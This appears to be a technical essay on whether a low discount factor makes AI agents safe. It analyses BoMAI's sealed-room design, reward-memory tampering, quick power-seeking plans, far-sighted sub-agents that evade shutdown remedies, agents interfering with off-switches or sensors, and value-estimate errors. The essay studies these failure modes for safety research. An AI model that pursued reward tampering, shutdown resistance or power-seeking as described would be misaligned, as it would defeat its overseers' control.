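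BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The agent maximises the undiscounted sum of rewards in the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0. An agent that expects 0.8 per step for another 20 steps would lose 16 units of reward by persuading the operator to leave.

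The safety argument is that BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward it is designed to maximize. Taking over a bank or a power station would therefore not increase that reward. A low γ alone would not rule out power-seeking, because an agent in the open world could still gain reward from power it obtained quickly.

The argument also requires BoMAI to believe that its rewards are final when the door opens. Cohen and colleagues point out that the computer stores the rewards in its memory, which somebody could alter later. The agent might theorize that its reward is the number the operator typed, or that it is the number in memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both theories fit everything the agent has observed. If it believed the second, it would have reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside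 the room that eventually changes the stored number. A hard cut-off in the objective can thus fail if the agent is mistaken about what the objective measures.

Their solution is to make BoMAI favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each theory gets a starting probability proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it uses and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells make a theory's starting probability 1,024 times smaller. A theory in which events outside the room affect the present rewards has to model those events as well as the room, so it should need more memory.

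Cohen and colleagues assume that every sufficiently accurate theory of this dangerous kind uses more memory than the true one. From this they prove that the probability that BoMAI will keep returning to such theories approaches 0 as β approaches 0. As evidence, they report that successful agents on a public set of learning tasks used more memory in larger environments, which supports the assumption only in a general way. The theorem also puts no limit on how long BoMAI takes to settle on a harmless theory, so it offers no protection in the early episodes.

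BoMAI learns partly by handing whole episodes to a human mentor, more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) prove in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor while asking for help less and less. The proof requires BoMAI to consider a set of theories large enough to include the truth about the whole world, so nobody could run the agent. Cohen and colleagues call it "not remotely tractable" and hope that designers can transfer its features to practical systems.

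Even a perfect BoMAI would have reason to mislead the operator, because a convincing answer earns as much reward as a correct one. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, since the agent gains nothing from any particular effect on the outside world. Operators could also ask in a later episode for the best argument against an earlier answer. But once the operator leaves the room, they may act on a persuasive but wrong answer about a medical treatment or a power grid before anyone asks for the counter-argument.

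## Which choices the bound constrains and which it leaves open

If training has produced an agent that really does maximise its discounted return, and the agent can predict what its actions will lead to, the bound on sacrifice holds exactly. The bound limits how much near-term reward the agent will give up for later reward, but an agent can often shape the distant future without giving anything up.

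### When present options tie

Imagine that an agent with γ = 0.5 has finished a report and can send it through either of two servers. Both choices earn the same rewards for the next 20 steps. The first server also leaves the agent with a password that will bring it a reward of 1 at every step from step 20 onward, and the second leaves it with nothing extra. The tail weight is

0.5^20/(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.0000019

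so the password is worth about two millionths of one immediate reward. An agent that maximises its return picks the higher total however small the difference, so it uses the first server every time, just as an agent with γ = 0.99 would. This is consistent with the bound, because the agent has sacrificed nothing.

Turner shows that as γ approaches 0, an optimal agent compares streams of reward the way a dictionary orders words, so a later reward matters only if all the earlier ones are equal. He also proves that ties between genuinely different actions almost never occur if each state's reward is drawn at random from a continuous range. But designers don't draw rewards at random. They like round numbers, and they often give no reward until a task is complete, which makes most choices tie on immediate reward.

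Language models that learn from problems with checkable answers are in this position. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as one step. An automatic checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for every token before it. They set γ slightly below 1 so that the shorter of two equally accurate ways of answering earns more. At γ = 0.9999, for example, a correct answer is worth 0.980 after 200 tokens and 0.971 after 300. On several sets of maths problems, the model's reasoning became much shorter with no loss of accuracy. Training can evidently act on a small difference when two options are otherwise equal, although the difference in this example is still about 5,000 times the value of the password.

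### How large a gap makes the tail irrelevant

Rewards have no natural unit, so a value of two millionths is not necessarily negligible. If the designer multiplies every reward by a million, the password is worth 1.9, and the agent still makes the same choices because every other value has grown in proportion. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of scaling rewards on simple learning agents that moved left or right along a chain of 50 states. Multiplying the rewards by 100 also multiplied the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best, by 100 in every state, but the agents learned about as well as before.

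The size of the tail therefore matters only in comparison with the action gap. To make the comparison exact, let D be the difference between the largest and smallest possible reward per step. For each action, find the most discounted reward the agent can collect over the first H steps if it starts with that action. Let Δ be the lead of the best action over the next best on this measure, which is the action gap for the first H steps alone. Rewards from step H onward can favour the next-best action by at most D times the tail weight. The leading action therefore remains the best one overall if

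γ^H/(1−γ) < Δ/D

Multiplying all rewards by 100 multiplies both Δ and D by 100, so the condition doesn't change. If the left-hand side is larger than the right, some pattern of later rewards would reverse the choice.

When H is 1, so that only the immediate reward counts as near-term, the condition rearranges to γ < Δ/(Δ + D). For longer stretches it has to be solved numerically, and this table gives the results, rounded down:

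| Action gap over the first H steps, as a share of D | γ must be below, for H = 1 | H = 20 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.893 | 0.966 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.818 | 0.948 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.742 | 0.929 |
| 0.001 | 0.00099 | 0.669 | 0.910 |

With a gap of 0, the tail is irrelevant only if γ = 0. For H = 20 or 100, though, even a small gap is enough to make the tail irrelevant at ordinary values of γ. The tail shrinks so quickly as γ falls that a gap a thousand times smaller lowers the limit on γ for H = 100 only from 0.966 to 0.910.

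The same reasoning explains a result about plans that end at a fixed step. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the smallest nonzero action gap is positive, and the tail eventually falls below it. A plan with enough steps left therefore starts with an action that is also optimal for the endless discounted problem. *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (2021) calls the required number of steps the turnpike integer. It also points out an exception for ties. If two first actions are equally good over the endless future, a plan that stops at a fixed step may keep rejecting one of them, however late it stops, because cutting off even a tiny tail can make the other action score higher.

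Researchers have found similar conditions for particular problems. *On Optimality of Greedy Policy for a Class of Standard Reward Function* (2011) studies a "restless bandit", where an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose condition keeps changing whether it picks them or not. How much a change in one option's condition alters the immediate reward depends on the other options. For a certain class of rewards and starting beliefs, the greedy choice is optimal if γ is no higher than the smallest such change in reward divided by the largest. If the smallest is half the largest, an agent with any γ up to 0.5 can ignore the future without losing reward. Here too, rescaling the rewards has no effect because the limit depends only on their ratio.

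Defenders of a low γ can answer the problem of ties by adding a small penalty for unusual actions, which creates a gap between actions that would otherwise tie. The penalty must exceed D times the tail weight. With D = 1, a penalty of 0.000002 outweighs any payoff that starts at step 20 when γ is 0.5, and 0.0003 is enough for step 100 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.99, outweighing a payoff from step 459 onward requires a penalty of almost 1, which is no longer small.

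It is hard to decide what counts as unusual. In the password example, sending a report through a server is routine, so the penalty might never apply. Holtman avoids this difficulty by penalising a specific event, setting off an alarm. His imagined agent earns reward for making paperclips, and alarms surround its computer and the sensor that counts the clips. The penalty for setting off an alarm is 200 times the most the agent could ever gain by tampering. Even if the agent has a 99% chance of evading the alarms, the expected penalty is twice that gain. But Holtman warns that a very large penalty gives the agent a reason to build defences around the alarmed zones, which wastes resources and could endanger bystanders.

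### Rewards that grow

The bound also needs a cap on reward. Suppose the reward an agent can get grows by a fraction g at every step. A reward that starts at 1 grows to (1+g)^t by step t, and discounting turns it into [γ(1+g)]^t, so γ(1+g) takes the place of the discount factor. If γ(1+g) is 1 or more, the sum of discounted rewards has no limit, so there is no limit to the sacrifice the agent might make.

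With γ = 0.9, the critical growth rate is about 11.1% per step. Consider an agent that can cash in an investment once, at any step. If the investment grows by 10% per step, waiting one step multiplies its discounted value by 0.9 × 1.10 = 0.99, so the agent cashes in immediately. At 12% growth the multiplier is 1.008, so waiting is always better and the agent never cashes in. Cashing in after 100 steps has 2.2 times the discounted value of cashing in now, even though the discount factor was supposed to make the agent ignore rewards that distant.

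Slower growth can still undermine the safeguard. If an agent with γ = 0.9 receives rewards that grow by 10% per step, it weighs them exactly as an agent with γ = 0.99 weighs constant rewards, so its effective horizon at ε = 1% is 459 steps instead of 44.

When economists model saving, they have to deal with rewards that may grow faster than discounting shrinks them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general condition γλ < 1, where λ limits how fast the scale of rewards can be expected to grow per step. In *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (2019), the return on a household's assets sets the limit on growth, but its effect depends on how reward responds to wealth. If reward rises with the square root of wealth, 12% growth in wealth raises reward by only 5.8% per step. With γ = 0.9, γλ is then about 0.95, and the agent's effective horizon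 is 95 steps at ε = 1%.

The simplest repair is to cap the reward. Holtman considers an agent that could tamper with its own hardware to register a reward of 10^10000. Even a 1% chance of success would make tampering attractive, and discounting barely helps. At γ = 0.9, the reward would have to be about 218,500 steps away before that chance was worth less than one unit of immediate reward. He therefore caps the reward at a high estimate of what the agent could earn without tampering, say 5,000 paperclips per step. At γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is then at most 50,000.

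A cap that suits the agent now may be too low later, and Holtman suggests letting people update it. If the agent expects them to raise the cap as it becomes more productive, it will again take future growth into account when choosing what to do. The danger depends on how long a step lasts, since 12% growth per second is unrealistic but 12% per year is an ordinary target for an investment fund.

### Plans that pay quickly

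The limit on sacrifice is tight only for payoffs that are far off. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can carry out a harmful plan in which it gives up one full reward now and receives a full reward at each of the ten steps from step 5 to step 14. Those ten rewards have a discounted value of 3.85, so the agent gains 2.85 by going ahead. If the payoff could continue forever, the designer would have to lower γ to about 0.75 to rule the plan out.

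More capable agents are likely to need fewer steps, which shortens the delay H and so raises the limit. At γ = 0.9, a weak agent that would need 100 steps to take over a computer network will give up at most 0.00027 in reward for the attempt. An agent that could do it in 10 steps will give up to 3.5, about 13,000 times as much. A designer who chose γ when the weak agent was the best available would have to choose a new value for the stronger one.

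An agent can also carry out a long project despite the limit if each stage is worth doing on its own. Suppose each stage gives a reward of −0.1 at the start and 0.3 five steps later. At γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth about 0.18 at the start, which outweighs the loss of 0.1, so the agent starts the next stage whenever it can. After 100 stages, it may have completed a 500-step project without having had a reason to plan one.

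Turner proves a general result that supports the same conclusion. If a set of policies is exactly the optimal set for some reward function at one value of γ, then for every other value of γ some reward function makes the same set optimal. A low γ therefore excludes no behaviour by itself. Anyone making a safety claim about γ also has to specify the rewards, including how soon a harmful plan could start to yield reward.

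### Steps and clock time

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large comparison of design choices in simulated control tasks, recommends starting with γ = 0.99 and then tuning it for each task. At ε = 1%, this value gives a horizon of 459 steps. How long that lasts depends on how often the agent acts: 46 seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second, and 15 months for an agent that acts once a day.

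The horizon can therefore change while γ stays fixed. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) shows that shortening the steps without adjusting γ makes the agent increasingly short-sighted in physical time. It proposes choosing γ for one unit of time and raising it to the power of the step length, so a robot that used 0.99 per step would use 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.998, if its steps became a fifth as long.

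For safety, a longer horizon is more worrying than a shorter one. An assistant that used to produce one token per step may later treat a whole research task as one step, which could stretch its horizon from a few paragraphs to several months. Designers may also exempt some steps from discounting. Ayoub and colleagues discount only the tokens a model uses for reasoning, not those for formatting and the final answer. This is sensible for shortening the reasoning, but a delay consisting only of exempt tokens does not reduce the model's discounted reward.

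If steps vary in length, the agent may be able to exploit the difference. Suppose γ is 0.9 and most steps last an hour, but one available action is to wait until a week-long process finishes. If the wait counts as a single step, the agent multiplies the reward at the end by 0.9. If it counts as 168 hours, the agent multiplies the reward by about 0.00000002. The designer can prevent this exploit by fixing the length of every step, or by discounting each reward by the time that has actually passed, as in the formula for uneven steps in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Either fix works only if the agent can't tamper with the clock.

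### Harm that arrives after the horizon

A low γ limits what the agent will give up now, equally whether the sacrifice would gain it power later or prevent a later disaster. Suppose a shortcut gains an agent with γ = 0.9 an extra 0.01 of reward today but eliminates the reward of 1 per step that it would otherwise receive from step 100 onward. Discounted to today, that loss is about 0.00027. The gain is about 38 times larger, so the agent takes the shortcut.

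*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. Xu and Hubinger want the agent to press it, since refraining stands for deception. But if the −10 stands for real damage, pressing is the harmful choice. An agent that presses in each of 100 episodes collects 100 and incurs 99 penalties, for a total of −890. Its short-sightedness makes it less likely to deceive anyone, but also worse at avoiding later damage.

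A low γ may even weaken one kind of caution. Turner and colleagues suggest that an optimal agent crossing a room will tend not to break a vase, because breaking it would reduce the agent's options. If those options would matter only much later, a short-sighted agent has almost no reason to preserve them.

Many harms never appear in the reward, and raising γ wouldn't make an agent avoid them. A low γ increases the risk only of late harms that the reward would have penalised. An overseer can penalise the agent for those at the time of the action, as the approval reward in MONA allows, but only if she foresees the harm.

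### Far-sighted successors

An agent's γ applies to its own choices, and the systems it builds don't automatically inherit it. The agent has no reason to raise its own γ, and none to build a more far-sighted system unless somebody rewards it for doing so. Suppose a company asks an agent with γ = 0.9 to train a factory controller and rewards it on delivery. If the agent follows the usual advice and starts the controller's training with γ = 0.99, it may well deliver a controller whose effective horizon is ten times its own. The bound on sacrifice doesn't restrict the agent here, because it acts for the immediate reward throughout and sacrifices nothing.

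The same indifference applies to safeguards. If adding one reduces the agent's reward by 0.01 and would only prevent losses from step 100 onward, the agent leaves it out. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore requires that a safely short-sighted agent never turn into, or create, an agent that makes decisions differently. One commenter on the post thinks the requirement about self-modification is hard to guarantee.

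Holtman calls the general problem of stopping such "sub-agents" in an emergency unsolved. An agent builds a sub-agent to increase its own reward, and copying its safety mechanisms into the sub-agent would usually not increase that reward. His partial remedy is to shut the main agent down when its expected return rises above a set level. A dangerously powerful sub-agent should raise the expected return, ideally before the main agent has finished building it. If the shutdown comes after the sub-agent has started running, the sub-agent may keep running.

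Combining this remedy with a low γ creates a further problem, because the expected return is discounted. At γ = 0.9 and with rewards between 0 and 1, anything a sub-agent achieves from step 100 onward adds at most 0.00027 to the main agent's expected return, so a sub-agent that grew powerful only after that point would hardly change it. To detect such a sub-agent, the operators would have to compute the expected return with a higher γ than the one the main agent uses to make decisions.

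## Random delays and uncertain survival

So far, every delay has had a fixed length. A real scheme may pay off after two steps or two hundred, and the agent often can't tell which. The tail bound still holds if rewards lie between 0 and R, because it applies to every possible outcome and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. An agent with γ = 0.9 still places almost no value on a payoff that can't begin before step 100, however uncertain its date.

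The average delay does not determine a payoff's discounted value. A payoff that takes 100 steps on average may have a small chance of arriving after one step, and at γ = 0.9 that chance can account for almost all of its value.

### Plans that are slow only on average

If a reward of 1 is certain to arrive at step 100, its weight at γ = 0.9 is 0.9^100, or 0.000027. Now let it arrive at step 1 with probability 10% and at step 111 with probability 90%. The average delay is still 100, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 111 = 100, but the expected weight is

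0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9^111 ≈ 0.09

This is about 3,400 times as much, so the agent may find the plan worth attempting just for the chance of quick success.

Uncertainty about the delay never lowers the expected weight below the weight at the average delay. For two equally likely delays, t − k and t + k, the expected weight is

(γ^(t−k) + γ^(t+k))/2 = γ^t · (γ^(−k) + γ^k)/2

If a reward is equally likely to arrive k steps before or k steps after step t, its expected weight is γ^t times the average of γ^k and its reciprocal. A positive number and its reciprocal add up to at least 2, so the expected weight is at least γ^t. The same holds for any spread of delays with an average of t, because γ^t is convex in t (its graph bends upwards), so arriving k steps early adds more weight than arriving k steps late removes. The size of the effect depends on the spread. At γ = 0.9, equal chances of 90 and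 110 steps give 1.6 times the weight of a certain 100, while equal chances of 50 and 150 give 97 times the weight.

The 10% chance of success at step 1 may look contrived, but a very ordinary kind of uncertainty has nearly the same effect. Suppose an agent guesses at a password once per step. Each guess succeeds with probability q = 1%, and a success brings a reward of 1 on the next step. The average wait is 100 steps. After each guess the agent either has its reward or is back where it started, so the expected weight W satisfies

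W = γ[q + (1−q)W], which gives W = γq/(1 − γ(1−q))

At γ = 0.9 this weight is 0.083, about 3,100 times the weight of a certain delay of 100 steps. At γ = 0.99 the weights are 0.50 for the random delay and 0.37 for the certain one, so the randomness makes much less difference. Randomness matters most when the average delay is far beyond the effective horizon, which is where a designer relies on a low γ.

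Lowering γ barely discourages the guessing, because each guess is a separate, short project. A guess is worth making if it reduces the agent's immediate reward by less than γq, which is 0.0099 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0090 at γ = 0.9.

A designer therefore needs a limit on the probability of early success. If a scheme starts to pay before step H with probability at most p, it is worth at most

R[p + (1−p)γ^H]/(1−γ)

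With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and H = 100, this stays below 0.01 only if p is below about 0.1%. Evidence about how long such schemes usually take can't establish that p is that small.

An agent facing these odds may also change its mind in a way that looks inconsistent. Dasgupta and Maskin's *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005) describes a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later, and both fruits have a small chance of ripening early. At first the bird may prefer the blackberries, partly because they might ripen early. As they stay unripe, that chance shrinks, and the bird may switch to the raspberries. It discounts at a constant rate throughout and does better by switching.

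The agent with the 10% chance behaves similarly. At first it would give up 0.09 of reward for the scheme. If nothing arrives at step 1, it is certain to wait another 110 steps, and the scheme is worth less than 0.00001. So a short-sighted agent may make a quick attempt and then drop it, which might at least be easier to notice than a patient plan. The password guesser has no such reason to stop, since its odds never get worse.

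*Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (2020) studies lotteries that pay a fixed prize on a random date. Anyone who maximises expected discounted utility must prefer such a lottery to receiving the same prize on the average date, but almost all the subjects in the paper's experiment, which used real incentives, violated this rule. Designers who judge a scheme with a random delay by whether they would bother with it themselves may well underestimate its appeal to the agent.

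### Averaging over several discount factors

γ itself may be uncertain. An agent that treats γ as its chance of survival may not know that chance, and a designer can't read off the discount factor of a trained network. Let the true value be γ₁ with probability p and a higher value γ₂ with probability 1−p. The expected weight of a reward t steps away is

D(t) = pγ₁^t + (1−p)γ₂^t = γ₂^t · [(1−p) + p(γ₁/γ₂)^t]

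Because γ₁/γ₂ is below 1, the last term in the brackets goes to zero as t grows, and D(t) approaches (1−p)γ₂^t. At long delays, the weight therefore shrinks by a factor of about γ₂ per step, however unlikely γ₂ is. No single γ reproduces these weights, because the factor per step changes with the delay. With equal odds on 0.9 and 0.99, one more step of delay multiplies the weight by 0.945 at the start, 0.965 at step 10 and 0.989 at step 50.

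A designer might be 99% sure that an agent has γ = 0.9 but allow a 1% chance that it has γ = 0.99. The probability-weighted average, 0.9009, would give a reward 100 steps away a weight of 0.000029. The expected weight is actually 0.0037, about 125 times as much. The expected total weight on rewards from step 100 onward is 0.37, compared with 0.00027 if γ were certainly 0.9. Nearly all of the 0.37 comes from the unlikely case, so the designer would learn more by testing for that case than by measuring the likely value more precisely.

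Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved the general result for interest rates, with projects such as limiting climate change in mind. The lowest rate corresponds to the highest γ. His main point is to average the weights, not the rates. The rate implied by the averaged weights starts at the average rate and falls towards the lowest possible one. The speed of this fall equals the weighted variance of the rates that still carry weight, so it is faster when those rates differ more. The near future is hardly affected. In the designer's example, the 1% doubt adds less than 2% to the weight at step 10 but multiplies the weight at step 100 by 139.

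Peter Sozou worked out a continuous version in 1998, which *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* applies to learning agents. If the hazard rate λ is unknown and follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the probability of surviving to time t is

∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1+kt)

with the integral running over all λ from 0 upwards. This is the hyperbolic discount function. Its weights shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, so there is no finite tail weight and no limit on what the agent might sacrifice. The paper notes that such values can be infinite even when rewards are bounded, and it considers only tasks that end.

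In its test environment, Pathworld, the agent chooses between paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends with a reward of i. Each episode has its own hidden hazard rate, which averages 0.05 per step. The agent learns value estimates for many values of γ at once and combines them to approximate the hyperbolic value. The combined estimate had a mean squared error of 0.002, while the estimates that used a single discount factor all had errors of at least 0.566.

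Uncertainty about the hazard also changes which path is best. An agent that used only the average hazard, equivalent to γ ≈ 0.95, would take the 9-step path. An agent that properly accounted for its uncertainty would average each path's value over the possible hazards, and it would look further ahead because the 16-step and 25-step paths would tie for best.

### Surviving makes the agent more patient

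An agent that doesn't know its hazard rate can learn about it by surviving. Dasgupta and Maskin use this to criticise Sozou's theory as an explanation of human preference reversals. People tend to become less patient as a reward approaches, but on his theory they should become more patient, because the longer they survive, the lower their estimate of the hazard should be.

An agent that is unsure of its chance of survival can make time-consistent plans, but its horizon grows the longer it survives, which is the wrong direction for a safeguard. For example, an agent might start out 99% sure that its chance of surviving each step is 0.9, and give a 1% probability to 0.99. Its chance of surviving 50 steps is 0.5% in the first case and 61% in the second. By Bayes' rule, if it reaches step 50, it should give the higher survival chance a probability of 54%, and if it reaches step 100, 99%.

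The inference is sound, but it can still be wrong for the agents that survive. If developers run 10,000 copies that each face a 10% risk at every step, about 52 will reach step 50, and all of them will assign a higher probability to the lower risk.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a stronger result for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1, and the paper interprets the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it dies. In a computable environment, this estimate tends to zero along the history AIXI experiences, even if the real danger persists. Only its own death could be evidence of the danger, and it can't learn from that. AIXI may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, as long as it never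 jumps.

A γ that the designer writes into the objective doesn't have this problem. It isn't an estimate of anything, so the agent doesn't revise it from experience.

### A stop that the agent cannot influence

A designer could also implement the survival reading literally, by switching the agent off with probability 1−γ after each step and having it maximise undiscounted reward. As the first section showed, the expected return is the same as under discounting. However, Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, caution that the equivalence holds only in expectation. With a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, the discounted return is always 10. With a random stop, the total averages 10 but has a standard deviation of about 9.5. The tail bound also holds only on average, because about one run in 194 reaches step 50, and the rewards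 in that run count in full.

These differences don't affect the choice of policy if the agent cares only about the average and can't influence the stop. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) use this in their work on robot safety, *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*. They want to know the probability that a system never leaves its safe region. Repeated updates to an estimate of that probability may not settle on a single answer, so they instead calculate the probability that the system stays safe until a random stop. Their proof explicitly assumes that the stop is independent of what the system does.

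*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes γ in an earlier robot-safety equation as an "episode continuing probability". That equation needs γ below 1 for stable learning and close to 1 for accuracy. The paper's own method, tested on humanoid robots, separates these two requirements. One parameter, λ, sets the average length of a random look-ahead, which is 1/(1−λ) steps, or 100 at λ = 0.99. Another sets the chance that the calculation uses the value estimate at the end of the look-ahead.

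In both papers, the stop exists only in the calculation. Nobody switches the robot off when the random number comes up, so the robot has no shutdown to prevent.

### A stop that the agent can influence

An agent may be able to influence a real off-switch, unlike a discount factor. An undiscounted agent that receives a reward of 1 per step and faces a 10% chance of being switched off after each step expects a total of 10. If it could cut that chance to 1%, it would expect 100, so it would give up as much as 90 to do so. An agent with γ = 0.9 and no off-switch also expects 10, but it can't raise that total in the same way, because nothing it does to its surroundings changes how its objective weights future rewards. A designer who replaces discounting with random shutdowns therefore gives the agent a strong reason to interfere with the shutdowns.

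Training can produce this tendency even if the agent doesn't plan. Ribera Borrell and colleagues show that the expected total reward equals the expected number of steps times the average reward per step, so a policy can increase the total by raising either factor. Their training formula credits each action with all the reward that follows until the run ends, so when rewards are positive, it reinforces actions that make runs longer.

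Discounting and a real risk of shutdown can also operate together. If the agent survives each step with probability s, a reward t steps away counts for (γs)^t. The table shows how much an agent that earns 1 per step would give up to remove a 10% risk of shutdown at every step:

| γ | Value with the 10% risk | Value without it | Most the agent would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.01 |
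| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 10 | 4.74 |
| 0.99 | 9.17 | 100 | 90.8 |

A low γ helps here, but 0.9 is not low enough to make the agent indifferent. Shutdown comes after ten steps on average, but because it could come earlier, the convexity argument implies that it matters more to the agent than a shutdown fixed at ten steps would.

Once an agent can affect how long it runs, adding a constant to every reward can change its best policy. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent which knows its environment avoids certain death if all rewards are positive and seeks it if all rewards are negative. This is because death is equivalent to a reward of zero at every later step, which is the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1 and the best when they range from −1 to 0. The researchers tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent destroys itself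 once it becomes capable enough to do so, but they admit that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses the incentive to survive to keep an agent within constraints. A simulated walker's chance of continuing falls whenever it exceeds limits on things like speed, joint torque or muscle use. Adding a constant κ to every reward increases the agent's (suitably scaled) objective by κ times the probability of surviving until a random step. The walker's reward is 1 minus its effort, so the constant 1 alone gives it a reason to stay within the limits. In one version, the walker keeps moving after a "termination" but stops earning credit.

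This seems a more promising use of random stopping than a uniform risk of shutdown, because the agent prolongs its rewards by behaving well, but it guarantees nothing about individual actions. The agent also has an incentive to influence whatever signal sets its chance of continuing, so if it can tamper with the sensors, it could gain by doing that instead of behaving well.

Rewarding the agent only when it finishes removes the reason to prolong a run, but discounting then makes it hurry. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analyses episodes that end as soon as the agent succeeds or fails. At γ = 0.9, a 50% chance of success at step 5 has a discounted value of 0.30, while a 90% chance at step 15 has a value of only 0.19, so the agent picks the less reliable plan. To keep the discounted value within ξ of the true probability of success in episodes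 of at most H steps, the paper requires γ ≥ (1−ξ)^(1/H). For ξ = 1% and H = 100, γ must be about 0.9999, so the agent hardly discounts within the episode.

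## Learned value estimates

The bound on sacrifice applies to true values, the discounted returns that actions really lead to. A trained agent acts on estimates of those values, and the estimation errors can be far larger than the value of the distant future. At γ = 0.9, with rewards between 0 and 1, all rewards from step 100 onward are together worth at most 0.00027. An error of 0.01 is about 38 times as large, so the error, rather than γ, can determine how the agent treats those later rewards.

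### Learning from the next estimate

An agent could learn the value of a state by waiting for all the later rewards and adding them up, but this is slow, and the totals can vary widely from one attempt to the next. Many algorithms use bootstrapping instead, which means learning from the next state's value estimate. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the algorithm computes the target

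r + γV̂(s′)

where V̂ is the current estimate, and moves V̂(s) part of the way towards it. Suppose V̂(s) is 4, V̂(s′) is 5, r is 1 and γ is 0.9. The target is 5.5, and an algorithm that moves a tenth of the way raises V̂(s) to 4.15. Q-learning does the same with an estimate Q̂(s, a) for each action, and its target uses the highest estimate among the actions available in s′.

The one-step target, r + γV̂(s′), contains a single factor of γ. A reward 100 steps away should be weighted by γ^100, but the agent never computes γ^100 directly. Repeated updates are supposed to pass the reward back one state at a time, so that V̂(s′) already includes the other 99 factors. With γ = 0.9, if V̂(s′) is too high by 0.5, the action leading to s′ looks 0.45 better than it is, however far away the predicted rewards are.

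Such mistakes are likely when a neural network computes the estimates, because the network gives similar values to situations that look alike. If quick rewards usually followed new passwords in training, the network may assign the same high value to a password whose payoff is a year away.

We can describe the effect of these errors exactly. Let e(s, a) be the gap between an estimate and its own target, averaged over chance:

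e(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − [r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

Moving the bracket to the other side gives

Q̂(s, a) = (r + e) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)

This is the equation for optimal values in the same environment with rewards of r + e instead of r. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate therefore maximizes an exactly geometrically discounted sum of rewards, but the rewards are r + e rather than r. A low γ makes the agent nearly indifferent to a phantom reward 100 steps away, but the agent gives full weight to one attached to its next action.

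### How errors add up

Suppose every update overshoots by the same amount b. Once the estimates settle, the error E in each of them consists of the new overshoot plus γ times the error in the next estimate:

E = b + γE, which gives E = b/(1−γ)

The error is 10b at γ = 0.9 and 100b at γ = 0.99. An error that is the same everywhere raises the estimated value of every option equally, so only an uneven error changes the agent's choices. For example, if the estimates overshoot by 0.01 at every step of a plan to collect passwords, and nowhere else, the plan's estimated value is 0.1 too high at γ = 0.9. That is about 376 times the most that rewards from step 100 onward could add.

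Random errors partly cancel. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show that along a fixed sequence of states without discounting, the error in a value is exactly the sum of the one-step errors that follow. If the one-step errors have a typical size σ and are only weakly related, their total grows with the square root of the number of steps. With a discount factor γ, an error k steps later is multiplied by γ^k. For independent errors, the typical total is then σ/√(1−γ²), which is 2.3σ at γ = 0.9 and 7.1σ at γ = 0.99.

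Developers usually watch the training loss, which measures one-step errors. Xu and colleagues point out that a small loss doesn't guarantee accurate values, because small errors at many later steps may add up. They also note that a discount factor γ below 1 limits this accumulation to a horizon of order 1/(1−γ), so a low γ does reduce the accumulated error.

The next question is how much a wrong estimate can cost. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, consider an agent that knows the immediate rewards and the probabilities of the next states, and whose value estimates are all within ε of the optimal values V\*. (In this section ε is a size of error, not a tail share.) Take the state where the agent loses most by following its estimates, and call that loss L. Let a be the best action there and b the one the agent picks. Since b looked at least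 as good as a, and each estimate is off by at most ε,

r(a) − r(b) ≤ 2γε + γ[V\*(after b) − V\*(after a)]

The loss consists of the difference in immediate reward and the difference in what follows. The agent continues with its own policy π after b, so

L = r(a) − r(b) + γ[V\*(after a) − V_π(after b)]

Substituting the first line into the second cancels V\*(after a) and leaves 2γε plus γ times the loss in the state after b, which can't exceed L. Therefore

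L ≤ 2γε + γL, and so L ≤ 2γε/(1−γ)

With ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02 at γ = 0.5, 0.18 at γ = 0.9 and 1.98 at γ = 0.99. If the agent learns values for actions instead of states, the loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ).

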